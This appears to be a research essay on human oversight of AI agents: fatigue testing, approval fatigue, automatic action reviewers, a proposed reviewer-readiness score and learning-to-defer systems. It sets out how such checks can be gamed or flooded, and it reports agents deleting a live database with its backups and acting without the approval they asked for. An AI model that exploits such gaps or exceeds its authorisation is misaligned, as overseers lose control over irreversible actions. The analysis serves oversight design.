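A fit person will sometimes fail, so docking pay for a failure punishes people for the test's errors. If the pass mark is two standard deviations worse than usual, a fit engineer who takes the test on 220 shifts a year will fail about five times. Losing £200 in pay for each failure would cost the engineer about £1,000 a year. Paying people for those shifts would cost the employer about 2.3% of the shift pay bill, plus the cost of cover, and would remove one of the main reasons to cheat.

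*Use of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Assess Alertness/Impairment* (Lerman, 2017) describes how clinicians responded to test errors in ExxonMobil's trial. They encouraged people with up to seven errors to stay alert, and considered limiting the work of those with eight to 11. For people with 12 or more, clinicians were advised to strongly consider limits and look for the cause. The three people judged unfit stayed off safety-sensitive work for between one day and about 60 days. Few employees would willingly take such a test if they expected to go two months without pay after failing it.

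PHI Health let staff take themselves off duty without penalty, which gave them an honest alternative to gaming the test. But crews may behave differently in the company's planned second phase, when failing the test could remove them from a shift.

Gilliland and Schlegel argue that colleagues will also notice who has failed, because that person doesn't start work, and that an unexplained failure invites more rumours than a positive drug test that a prescription can explain. They criticise the companies selling tests for avoiding the subject. Stroer and colleagues say the products are not meant to be used for immediate discipline, and advise employers to write down in advance when and how they will investigate the cause of a failure.

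Employers can limit the damage by controlling who sees the score. A supervisor planning cover only needs to know whether someone is available, while the person and an occupational health clinician may need the score. Leslie recommends similar limits for camera footage, including restricting access to people who need it, switching cameras off when the truck is parked, and deleting footage after review unless it shows an incident. Drivers accept cameras more readily when they can see their own recordings.

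Stored results can end up in court. HDT's *How driver-facing cameras can help or hinder legal cases and insurance claims* reports that lawyers think footage can either clear a driver of blame or give an injured person's lawyers a long record of earlier mistakes. Test scores could have the same effect. If an employer let an engineer approve a deletion after failing a test, the score would be evidence against the employer. That risk gives employers a reason to act on failures, or not to test at all.

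Giving drivers feedback had mixed effects in the trucking study by Dinges and colleagues. At night, drivers closed their eyes less and kept to their lanes better when the devices gave feedback. They also slept about 45 minutes longer on days off. But they did worse on the reaction test. US drivers' lapses at night rose from 3.1 to 4.6 per test, and Canadian drivers' lapses by day rose from 1.9 to 3.9. Dinges and colleagues suggest that this happened because responding to the devices took effort. But every driver had the two weeks without feedback first, so boredom with the study or growing tiredness could also explain the increase. Feedback can also teach people how to game a score, which is one reason for an AI agent to use signals the reviewer never sees.

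### The workers' case and the employers' reply

Workers worry that employers will use safety monitoring for other purposes. Construction workers have resisted location sensors because managers might discover when workers were idle, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*. In a survey reported in *Using Core Elements of Health and Safety Management Systems*, 58% of respondents said they were personally concerned about trust in the data from workplace sensors.

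A test can also disadvantage people who are older or ill. Gilliland and Schlegel note that ageing can slow people in ways that resemble the effects of some drugs. Comparing people with their own earlier scores solves part of the problem, but the employer still has to decide when a gradual decline matters. At PHI Health, people failed 2.3% of tests after sleeping more than nine hours, compared with 1.5% after sleeping seven to nine hours. Mollicone and colleagues suggest that illness may explain both the long sleep and the poor scores, so the test could single out people with undisclosed illnesses. Stroer and colleagues add that few products have been rigorously tested with workers of different ages or with cognitive disabilities.

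Workers can also argue that the test blames individuals for bad schedules. Dinges and colleagues' results support this argument, because telling US drivers that they were tired did not lead them to sleep more on working days. Before the feedback began, the drivers slept an average of 5 hours 14 minutes on working days and 6 hours 32 minutes on days off. With feedback, they slept an hour longer on days off, but only 5 hours 1 minute on working days.

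Employers reply that the alternatives are worse. A urine test can detect drugs someone took at the weekend without showing whether they are impaired now, and it doesn't detect tiredness. Gilliland and Schlegel report that performance tests appeal to workers and unions partly because they are less intrusive. Employers also have a duty to colleagues and the public. ExxonMobil's test also led to treatment for one employee who did not know he was ill.

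Employers can also point to better safety, though the evidence is thin. Stroer and colleagues cite research in which 82% of employers using such technology reported that safety improved. Gilliland and Schlegel warn that any official-looking test might make people more careful for a while, even if its scores meant nothing. An employer would need to compare a real test with a dummy one to rule this out.

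The employers' reply about schedules is convincing only if they act on what they learn. A company that finds a high failure rate among people on 24-hour shifts could shorten the shifts, or it could replace the people. Monitoring can strengthen a worker's position. Some truckers interviewed for *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* said that electronic diaries and monitors helped them resist managers who pushed them to break fatigue rules, because both sides were looking at the same data. Giving workers' representatives the failure rates for each shift, without names, would help in the same way.

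### Privacy and employment law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat, except for medical or safety reasons. An introductory passage of the Act says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

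A camera that measures how long a reviewer's eyes stay closed is therefore outside the ban, but one that labels the reviewer as angry or bored is probably banned unless the employer can show a real medical or safety purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, those exceptions are narrow and do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. That could be a problem for products marketed as detecting many types of impairment. Five of the 15 companies in Stroer and colleagues' review claimed to detect all seven types considered, including one that covered stress and mental distress. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

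A system outside the ban may still count as high-risk if it uses AI to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance. From December 2027, employers would have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. A simple reaction test that counts lapses by a fixed rule is probably not an AI system under the Act.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to such a test. A failing score may count as health data, especially if the employer links it to an illness or a sleep disorder. Employers then need a specific legal ground, such as an occupational health assessment by someone bound by professional secrecy. Workers' consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so an employer should have a person review any failure that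 would lead to someone losing pay or a job. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

The Americans with Disabilities Act lets US employers require a medical examination of current staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission distinguishes tests of how well someone performs a task from tests of how their body responds. By that standard, a reaction test is less likely to count as a medical examination than a pupil scan. But it probably does count if a clinician gives it to look for illness, as at ExxonMobil, and the employer must then keep the results confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

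## Building the check into an AI agent's escalations

Companies that build AI agents have detailed rules about which actions need a person's approval, but far fewer about whether that person is fit to decide. An approval usually counts if it comes from the right account, even if the account's owner has just woken up or hasn't studied the request.

### What agents ask for now

The usual safeguard is a prompt before a risky step. According to *Safety and approvals*, Mistral AI's Work agent stops before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that can keep using websites after the user has closed their computer. The agent pauses for confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a booking or a payment.

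Users can often approve many actions at once. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, a coding agent, can approve a single action or every action of that type for the rest of the session. ChatGPT also offers an "always allow" option for some connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. These options save time, but they mean the user decides earlier. For example, an engineer who chooses "always allow" at 2 p.m. has already approved whatever the agent does with that permission at 4 a.m.

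Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more thought to the reviewer. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders than for minor changes. Reviewers should see the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences. If they don't answer in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should default to something safe, usually blocking the action. The log should record who decided and when. AWS also advises companies to check their records for signs of tired reviewers, but by then the decisions have taken effect. In the 4 a.m. case, the company would find the engineer's name and eight-second reply in the log only after the old database was gone.

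An AI agent may go ahead even when nobody answers its request for approval. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* documents an industrial platform on which a new agent asks for no approval until the company changes its settings. The company can put each action in one of three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the controlled lane, it needs explicit approval. In the supervised lane, it asks, waits, and then follows the company's setting for unanswered requests. By default, it waits five minutes and then goes ahead "as if a person approved it".

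HiveMQ recommends the controlled lane for stopping a production line or deleting records, and says this lane should reject unanswered requests. For unstaffed hours, it suggests paging someone on call, running the agent only when staff are present, or letting the action proceed after a short wait where that is acceptable. It also suggests relaxing a controlled lane to a supervised one overnight. That may be harmless for a sensor setting, but for a deletion it would give the agent more freedom when people are least able to stop it.

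OpenAI has come closer than most to checking the person. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" that paused Operator, a browser agent, on sites such as email when the user became inactive or left the page. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that watch mode was extended to banking in Operator's successor. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes, however, that this successor could sometimes go ahead without the feedback it had asked for. Like a car's check for blinking or head movement, watch mode could show that someone was there but not that they understood what they saw.

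Both products have gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, the product whose cloud browser can work unattended.

Developers measure whether agents ask when they should. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it, and in every test that involved a financial transaction. These figures don't measure how good people's answers were.

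### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The two figures may be based on different prompts, so they don't show that the approval rate rose.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved a refusal. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. Even so, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command. An agent that has to delete a database during a migration might get a better answer by asking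 about the whole migration than by asking only about the command that deletes the database.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

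That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. Users also interrupted for different reasons, most often to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but not that they would have spotted a dangerous command.

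Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A readiness check attached to the approval prompt would never run in those sessions.

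### What people catch

To test how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

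Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, but the difference is consistent with approval fatigue.

Even a perfect readiness check would have helped only a little with this kind of prompt, because tiredness built up during the session was a small part of the problem. If the check had kept every tester as careful as those early in a session, they would have refused about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. The other 874 would still have gone through, because most fresh testers missed them too.

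The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting their own company's records might do much better. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing manual approval. People might also help as second reviewers if they noticed what the software missed, but in this experiment they rarely did. The testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

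Since August 2026, the automatic reviewer has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the engineer's deletion. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user may then have to judge several risky actions without having followed the work for hours.

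OpenAI has made a similar change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked to approve all 720.

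Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The user knows what they meant, so it may be more useful to ask them what they authorised than whether a command looks safe.

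When an automatic reviewer is in place, people receive fewer requests, and a larger share of them are hard. A check that relies on watching someone make dozens of decisions will then have little data.

### A proposed readiness score

The Human Readiness Score, proposed in Sato's (2026) *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, is the most explicit proposal for checking the person. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. An individual's draft is not a standard, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Sato introduced the score in June 2026, and the current version dates from September.

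Control software outside the agent calculates the score before it accepts each approval. The score runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts:

score = 0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional state.

| Part | Weight | Scores 1 when | Scores 0 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | The person answers at their usual pace for the session | Answers take less than 3 seconds |
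| Variety | 0.20 | Recent decisions differ | The last ten decisions are identical |
| Reasons | 0.20 | The person writes a reason whenever the system recommends one | The person never does |
| Session length | 0.20 | The session is in the first quarter of the company's maximum | The session has passed the maximum |
| Emotional state | 0.15 | There are no warning signs | Response times are erratic, the written reasons sound negative, and the person has reported a problem |

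A score below 0.40 isn't enough to stop someone. The software must also find at least one of these signals:

- the last five approvals were more than 60% faster than the person's usual pace for the session;
- three or more approvals in a row took less than 10 seconds each;
- the person gave reasons for fewer than 10% of the approvals where the system recommended them.

The software then notifies the person that it has detected fatigue and rejects further approvals from them for 30 minutes. Companies can set this rest at anything from ten minutes to 24 hours. After the rest, the software shows the waiting requests again before it accepts new approvals. Sato also requires a second person who can take over during the rest.

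### Three reviewers and their scores

Suppose that early in a session, a reviewer approves everything in under three seconds and gives no reasons. After ten approvals, the scores for speed, variety and reasons are all 0. Session length and emotional state still get full marks, so the total score is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Two of the extra signals are also present, and the software stops the reviewer.

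A second reviewer is exhausted after a night without sleep. They answer slowly but steadily, write a reason each time and have just made three identical decisions. The speed part of their score is 1, because the software compares them with their own pace in the same session, and they have been slow throughout. The three identical decisions lower the variety part to 0.7. Every other part is 1, so the overall score is 0.94.

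The third reviewer is an expert who usually takes 20 seconds per request but is now handling ten simple, harmless ones. The expert approves each in six seconds without writing a reason. Six seconds is slightly above the three-second limit, so speed scores 0.18. The total score is 0.39, and the software stops the expert even though all ten approvals were correct.

| Part | Weight | Approves in under 3 seconds | Exhausted but steady | Fast expert |
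|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Variety | 0.20 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reasons | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Session length | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotional state | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.35** | **0.94** | **0.39** |

Even the careless reviewer gets several approvals through, because the score is still 0.41 after seven identical decisions and drops below the floor only on the eighth. The reviewer could also paste "looks fine" into the reasons box each time. This would raise the score from 0.35 to 0.55, too high even to log a warning, because the software checks only whether a reason is given, not whether it makes sense.

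Another of Sato's rules could cancel the rest break. An attacker who controlled an agent might flood a reviewer with trivial requests so that the software blocked the reviewer just before an important decision. To prevent this, the software must raise an alert instead of imposing the break if more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. But a reviewer who works with a single agent gets all their requests from one session, so if more than 40% of them arrived in the last 15 minutes, the reviewer can keep approving requests despite the low score.

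Sato's example appears to have this problem. A purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the reviewer's time per approval falls from 45 seconds to under three seconds. Sato has the software impose the 30-minute rest, but because one agent sent all the requests, the 40% rule would probably replace the rest with an alert.

### The first decision of the day

At the first escalation of the day, the software has almost no evidence about the person. It has no usual pace for the session, no series of decisions and no record of the person giving reasons. Sato's scoring rules don't set a value for a missing baseline, so a developer would have to choose one.

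If the developer gives full marks where evidence is missing, the engineer who approves the deletion eight seconds after waking scores close to 1. If the developer gives 0 for speed and reasons, the engineer still gets full marks for variety, session length and emotional state, which add up to 0.55. Reporting a problem would lower the score by only another 0.05, and the deletion goes ahead in every case.

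A company could raise the floor to 0.60, the highest that Sato allows. This would change nothing if missing evidence gets full marks, but if it gets zero, the higher floor could stop everyone who approves a first request without giving a reason, including people who are wide awake.

Earlier sessions on the same day count towards session length, so reviewers can't reset it by logging out and back in. But scores lapse at midnight, so a reviewer who has worked several sessions since 6 p.m. loses that history just as alertness starts to fall overnight. The score also counts only hours spent reviewing. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours but has just logged in gets the top score for session length.

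### Judging the score as a test

The score has no reference standard. Sato describes its thresholds as "calibrated for general enterprise deployment" but cites no trial in which people with low scores made worse decisions. The draft leaves open how to adjust the thresholds for countries with different workplace safety rules. For now, a company can't tell whether a run of quick approvals means the reviewer is tired, bored or dealing with easy requests.

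The parts are reasonable guesses. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment gives some support for counting session length. The luggage screeners sped up as they tired, which supports counting speed, but the air traffic controllers slowed down, and the score doesn't penalize slow reviewers. The emotional part is harder to defend. A reviewer who writes "this backup is missing and the plan is dangerous" has done what the company needs, yet software that looks for negative wording could count the comment as a warning sign.

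Nobody has published the score's sensitivity or specificity. Under the default settings, the arithmetic makes its sensitivity zero on a person's first decision of the day. A trial with planted faults could estimate its specificity and its sensitivity on later decisions, and test whether it predicts mistakes better than a count of the requests the person has already handled.

Sato forbids the software to show reviewers their score, which makes the score harder to game. If the score falls below 0.55, the software logs a warning but doesn't have to tell the reviewer, who may first hear about the problem when the 30-minute rest begins. PHI Health's air ambulance crews saw their results at once and could take themselves off duty. A message such as "you are answering much faster than you were an hour ago" would give reviewers a similar chance to step away without revealing the formula.

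Privacy rules make the score harder to improve. Sato treats the score as personal data and requires companies to delete the data behind it at the end of each day unless the person agrees to longer storage. Deletion limits how an employer can use the score against someone, but it also prevents the software from comparing a reviewer's response times across days. Without that comparison, the exhausted reviewer's slow pace looks normal. A company could ask reviewers for permission to keep a few weeks of response times, although employees may not feel free to refuse.

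### Fitting the check to the escalation

A single score can't suit every escalation, because the evidence available about the person varies so much. Someone who approves 200 small purchases a day produces plenty of data, so the company can watch for changes in speed, limit the length of sessions and plant faults to measure how many the reviewer catches. A three-minute reaction test before each request would be impractical, since the 47 requests in Sato's example would need 141 minutes of testing in a 90-minute period. One test at the start of the shift is more realistic.

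When a decision is rare and grave, the company has no series of recent answers to examine, but it can spend several minutes checking the person each time. Before the agent reaches the step, the software can confirm that a qualified person with the right authority is available. It can then give that person a short reaction test and a question about the case that can be checked against the company's records. The company has to use practice on a copy of the system instead of planted faults, because someone who sees three such requests a year would need decades to produce a meaningful error rate.

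A person's fitness to decide is hardest to check outside working hours. They may have been asleep a minute earlier, so they are likely to be groggy and the software has no recent activity to observe. A reaction test is most useful here, provided that the company compares the result with the person's daytime scores on the same phone. The agent should also treat a very fast approval as a reason to ask again.

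The table sorts the industrial lessons by type of escalation.

| Industrial lesson | Rare and grave | Frequent and routine | Out of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check qualifications and authority in advance | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over, if the rota is up to date |
| Require recent evidence that the person is available | Carries over: ask before the agent reaches the step | Carries over: each answer is evidence | In part: there is nothing to observe until the page goes out |
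| Test reactions | In part: can reveal sleepiness but not poor judgement | In part: once a shift, not before each request | In part: can reveal grogginess, but the person may have to wait and retest |
| Compare people with their own rested scores | In part: someone must collect the scores beforehand | Carries over, if the company can keep data from other days | In part: use daytime scores from the same phone |
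| Plant known faults | Fails in live work: use practice cases | Carries over | Fails: it would wake people for fake requests |
| Ask a question that only the file can answer | Carries over | In part: ask about a sample of requests | In part: a groggy person may find the answer but miss what it means |
| Limit time on duty | Fails: the decision takes only minutes | Carries over | In part: count hours awake, not hours spent reviewing |
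| Set the pass mark by the cost of each mistake | In part: the harm is clear, but the share of impaired people is not | Carries over: planted faults help to measure the errors | Carries over: expect more impairment and set a stricter mark |

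## What the AI should do when the person is not ready

Suppose the 4 a.m. engineer fails the check, and nobody else is ready to decide whether the agent should delete an old database. The agent's fallback is what it does next, and the company has to choose it before the agent starts work. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone could undo a mistake.

### Six fallbacks

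| Fallback | When it is defensible | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay is cheap and the person will recover | The situation changes in the meantime |
| Ask someone else | Another qualified person has the authority and the time | The replacement is just as tired, or doesn't know the case |
| Ask two people | A wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal | Both rely on the same faulty summary |
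| Take a reversible step | A milder action buys time | The step turns out to be permanent |
| Stop safely | Continuing is dangerous and there is a safe place to stop | The agent stops halfway through a change |
| Decide itself | Delay would do more harm than the model's likely mistakes, and a ready person agreed to this in advance | The model is wrong about the very cases it needed help with |

Waiting is probably the best option for the deletion, because a few more hours of storage cost little and the engineer should soon be less groggy. The agent can do other work in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the undecided action, then checking them against current data before running them. For example, somebody may have started using the old database again by 9 a.m.

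Requiring two people to approve a request makes a wrong approval less likely but blocks more sound requests. Suppose a fit reviewer judges 95% of requests correctly, whether sound or faulty, and a groggy one 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the pair approves 1.5% of faulty requests, compared with 30% for the groggy reviewer alone, but blocks 33.5% of sound ones. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both read the same summary from the agent.

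A reversible first step would be to cut off access to the database now and wait a week before deleting it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing an agent's work requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Any backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

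Like the car on the motorway, the agent needs a safe place to stop. Stopping a move with half the customers in each database may cause more trouble than finishing it. Like AWS's guidance, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has the system follow a safe default when nobody answers in time. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, adds the option of narrowing the action when nobody with authority is available. For instance, the agent might delete only the test accounts.

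An AI that pages another person still needs a fallback, since that person may not answer either. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates how agents cope with failures, counts something as a fallback only if it moves the task forward. In one of its emergency-department examples, an agent responds to a registration problem by having staff take the patient's name verbally and storing the details locally.

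### Who should decide the flagged cases

If the decision can't wait, the company has to choose between the person who failed the check, the model and a colleague. Suppose a fit person is right 95% of the time, an impaired person 70% and the model 90%. Suppose also that the person is impaired in 2% of decisions, and that the check catches 90% of impaired people and clears 95% of fit people. In 10,000 decisions, it flags 670 people, of whom 180 are impaired and 490 are fit. The flagged people are still right about 88% of the time.

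| Who decides the 670 flagged cases | Right answers among them | Change in accuracy over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The person who failed | 592 | None |
| The model | 603 | +0.12 points |
| A second person, untested | 633 | +0.42 points |
| A second person who passes the check | 636 | +0.45 points |

Handing the cases to the model gains so little because most of the people it replaces are fit. It gets 36 more cases right than the 180 impaired people would, but about 25 fewer than the 490 fit people would. An untested colleague does better because 98% of colleagues are fit. If the delay did no harm, waiting until the original person has recovered would do as well as finding a tested colleague.

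The ranking depends on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and gives the effect on overall accuracy, in percentage points.

| Assumption changed | Hand to the model | Hand to an untested colleague |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.12 | +0.42 |
| Base rate is 0.5% | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Base rate is 20% | +3.40 | +3.40 |
| Specificity is 90% | −0.13 | +0.39 |
| Impaired people are right 88% of the time | −0.21 | +0.12 |
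| The model is right on only 75% of escalated cases | −0.89 | +0.42 |
| The colleague doesn't know the case and is right 85% of the time | +0.12 | −0.22 |

The model should take over from a flagged person only if

share of flagged people who are impaired > (ready person's accuracy − model's accuracy) ÷ (ready person's accuracy − impaired person's accuracy).

Here the right-hand side is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, and the actual share of flagged people who are impaired is 27%. If the base rate falls below about 1.4% or the specificity below about 93%, that share drops below 20% and handing flagged cases to the model does harm. The row with 88% uses a seven-point gap between ready and impaired people, like the gap between the best and worst groups in the luggage-screening experiment. With a gap that small, the model should take over only if more than 71% of flagged people are impaired.

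If 20% of colleagues are impaired, which might be true of people woken at night, an untested colleague is on average no better than the model. Testing the colleague raises the gain from 3.4 points to 4.4. A colleague who is awake in another time zone would do about as well without a test.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model is right 90% of the time on escalated cases. Agents often escalate because a case is unusual or the model is unsure, so the model may be much less accurate on these cases than on average. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, which understates the benefit of waiting when the decision is whether to delete something.

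### Planning around a person's workload

The calculation above ignores that each decision can leave a person more tired for the next one. Zhang and colleagues built this fatigue into a learning-to-defer system called FALCON. They treat a working session as a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which each choice changes the situation for the next one and total penalties must stay within limits.

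FALCON chooses whether the person or the model decides each case, based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. The system earns a point for each right answer, whether it comes from the person or the model, so it can score higher by saving the person's best hours for cases the model is likely to get wrong.

The person's accuracy first rises as they warm up:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ *a*)², until *n* reaches *a*.

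After that, it declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + exp[*k*(*n* − *b*)]).

Here *a* is the length of the warm-up, *b* is the point where half the decline has happened and *k* sets how steep the decline is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and never falls below 70%. In a session of 200 cases, this person would peak after 10 cases, fall to 85% after 75 and be at about 72% after 100. A model that was right 90% of the time would become more accurate than this person after about 68 cases.

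FALCON also has upper and lower limits on how much it uses the person. It learns by trial and error, maximising

right answers − *u* × (use above the upper limit) − *v* × (use below the lower limit).

During training, *u* grows while the system asks the person too often, and *v* grows while it asks too rarely. Limiting the share of cases sent to the person to between 55% and 65%, for example, leaves the model with about 40%. The lower limit matters for oversight because without it, a system trained only for accuracy could stop consulting people altogether.

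Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on image-labelling tasks. They averaged each method's accuracy over different ways of dividing the work between person and model.

| Task | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions evoked by photographs | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Collagen fibres under a microscope | 86.1 | 84.6 |

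On the everyday objects, FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired quickly. For fatigue patterns it had not specifically trained on, FALCON scored 71.7 against 67.5 when people tired quickly, and 79.7 against 77.3 when they stayed accurate throughout. Giving an ordinary method a memory of the session, but not FALCON's way of planning ahead, helped only when the model handled most of the cases.

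But these tests used simulated people, whose accuracy followed the curve, rather than real ones. The test closest to real fatigue used a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That curve was applied to simulated experts labelling colon tissue. In the simulations, every case also tires the person equally, and nobody recovers until the session ends.

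FALCON would also be wrong about the 4 a.m. engineer. It counts cases, not hours awake, so *n* = 0 for somebody who has just been woken up. In the example above, the system would predict that this person will be right 90% of the time and will improve over the next ten cases.

### Learning from a person's recent answers

Mou and colleagues' system learns from whether the person's recent answers were right, instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. A recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of the session and updates it with each new case and whether the person's last answer was right. If the model decided the last case, the system reuses the most recent result it has for the person.

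For each case, the network gives a score to every possible answer and to the option of deferring. The scores add up to 1. In training, the system minimises

−log(score of the right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of deferring).

Let *h* be the person's current chance of being right and *m* the chance that a given answer is right. The average loss is lowest when the score for deferring is *h* ÷ (1 + *h*) and the score for the answer is *m* ÷ (1 + *h*). The denominators are the same, so the system defers when *h* is at least the largest *m*. This is the basic deferral rule applied to a person who changes over time.

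With the earlier figures of 94% for an alert engineer and 85% for the model, deferring scores 0.48 and the model's answer scores 0.44, so the engineer decides. Just after waking, the engineer's figure is 60%. Deferring then scores 0.38 and the model's answer scores 0.53, so the model decides.

The researchers tested this on the small photographs from the public dataset mentioned earlier. They picked three of the 2,571 people who had labelled the photographs, choosing ones whose accuracy changed a lot and in a clear pattern. They trained the system with simulated people who followed those three accuracy curves, then replayed the 200 real answers each of the three had given.

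| Person | Ordinary deferral, simulated | New system, simulated | New system without feedback, simulated | Gain with real answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses after about 120 images | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% | +3.8 points (1.7 to 6.0) |
| Slumps briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% | +1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Declines late, then partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | +0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9) |

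The replay is weaker evidence than it looks because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same sessions that the researchers replayed. The system had therefore already learned roughly when each person's accuracy would drop, which an employer can't know about a future shift. This also explains why the system lost at most 0.36 points in the simulation when it got no feedback about the person's answers, since it could already infer most of what it needed from how far into the session the person was.

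Feedback became more useful when simulated people departed from their usual pattern. If accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points, depending on the person. Feedback was less useful when it came late. For the simulated person whose accuracy collapsed, delivering results only every ten images cut its contribution from 0.36 points to 0.15. It may take weeks to discover that an approved deletion was a mistake, so a system that reviews such decisions would have very little recent feedback.

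Mou and colleagues also tested chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist. They based its decline on published graphs of how closely trainees' draft reports matched the final versions over a working week. When they scaled the changes to the accuracy of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect who should decide, which would have left the system little to adapt to. They therefore exaggerated the changes until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. In this version, which they call a stress test, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

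### A system that stops asking can't see recovery

A system that learns from a person's answers works only if the person keeps answering. Suppose the engineer makes two mistakes at 4 a.m. and the system gives every later case to the model. By 10 a.m. the engineer is rested and more accurate than the model, but the system's latest results for the engineer are still the two mistakes. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest occasionally deferring to the person just to gather feedback.

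*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for experts who come and go or become less reliable. The method learns only from the option it chooses, and some of the time it picks at random from all the available options. If it did this for 6% of requests and the options were to approve, refuse or ask the engineer, it would approve 2% of requests at random. That is tolerable for labelling photographs but not for deleting customer records.

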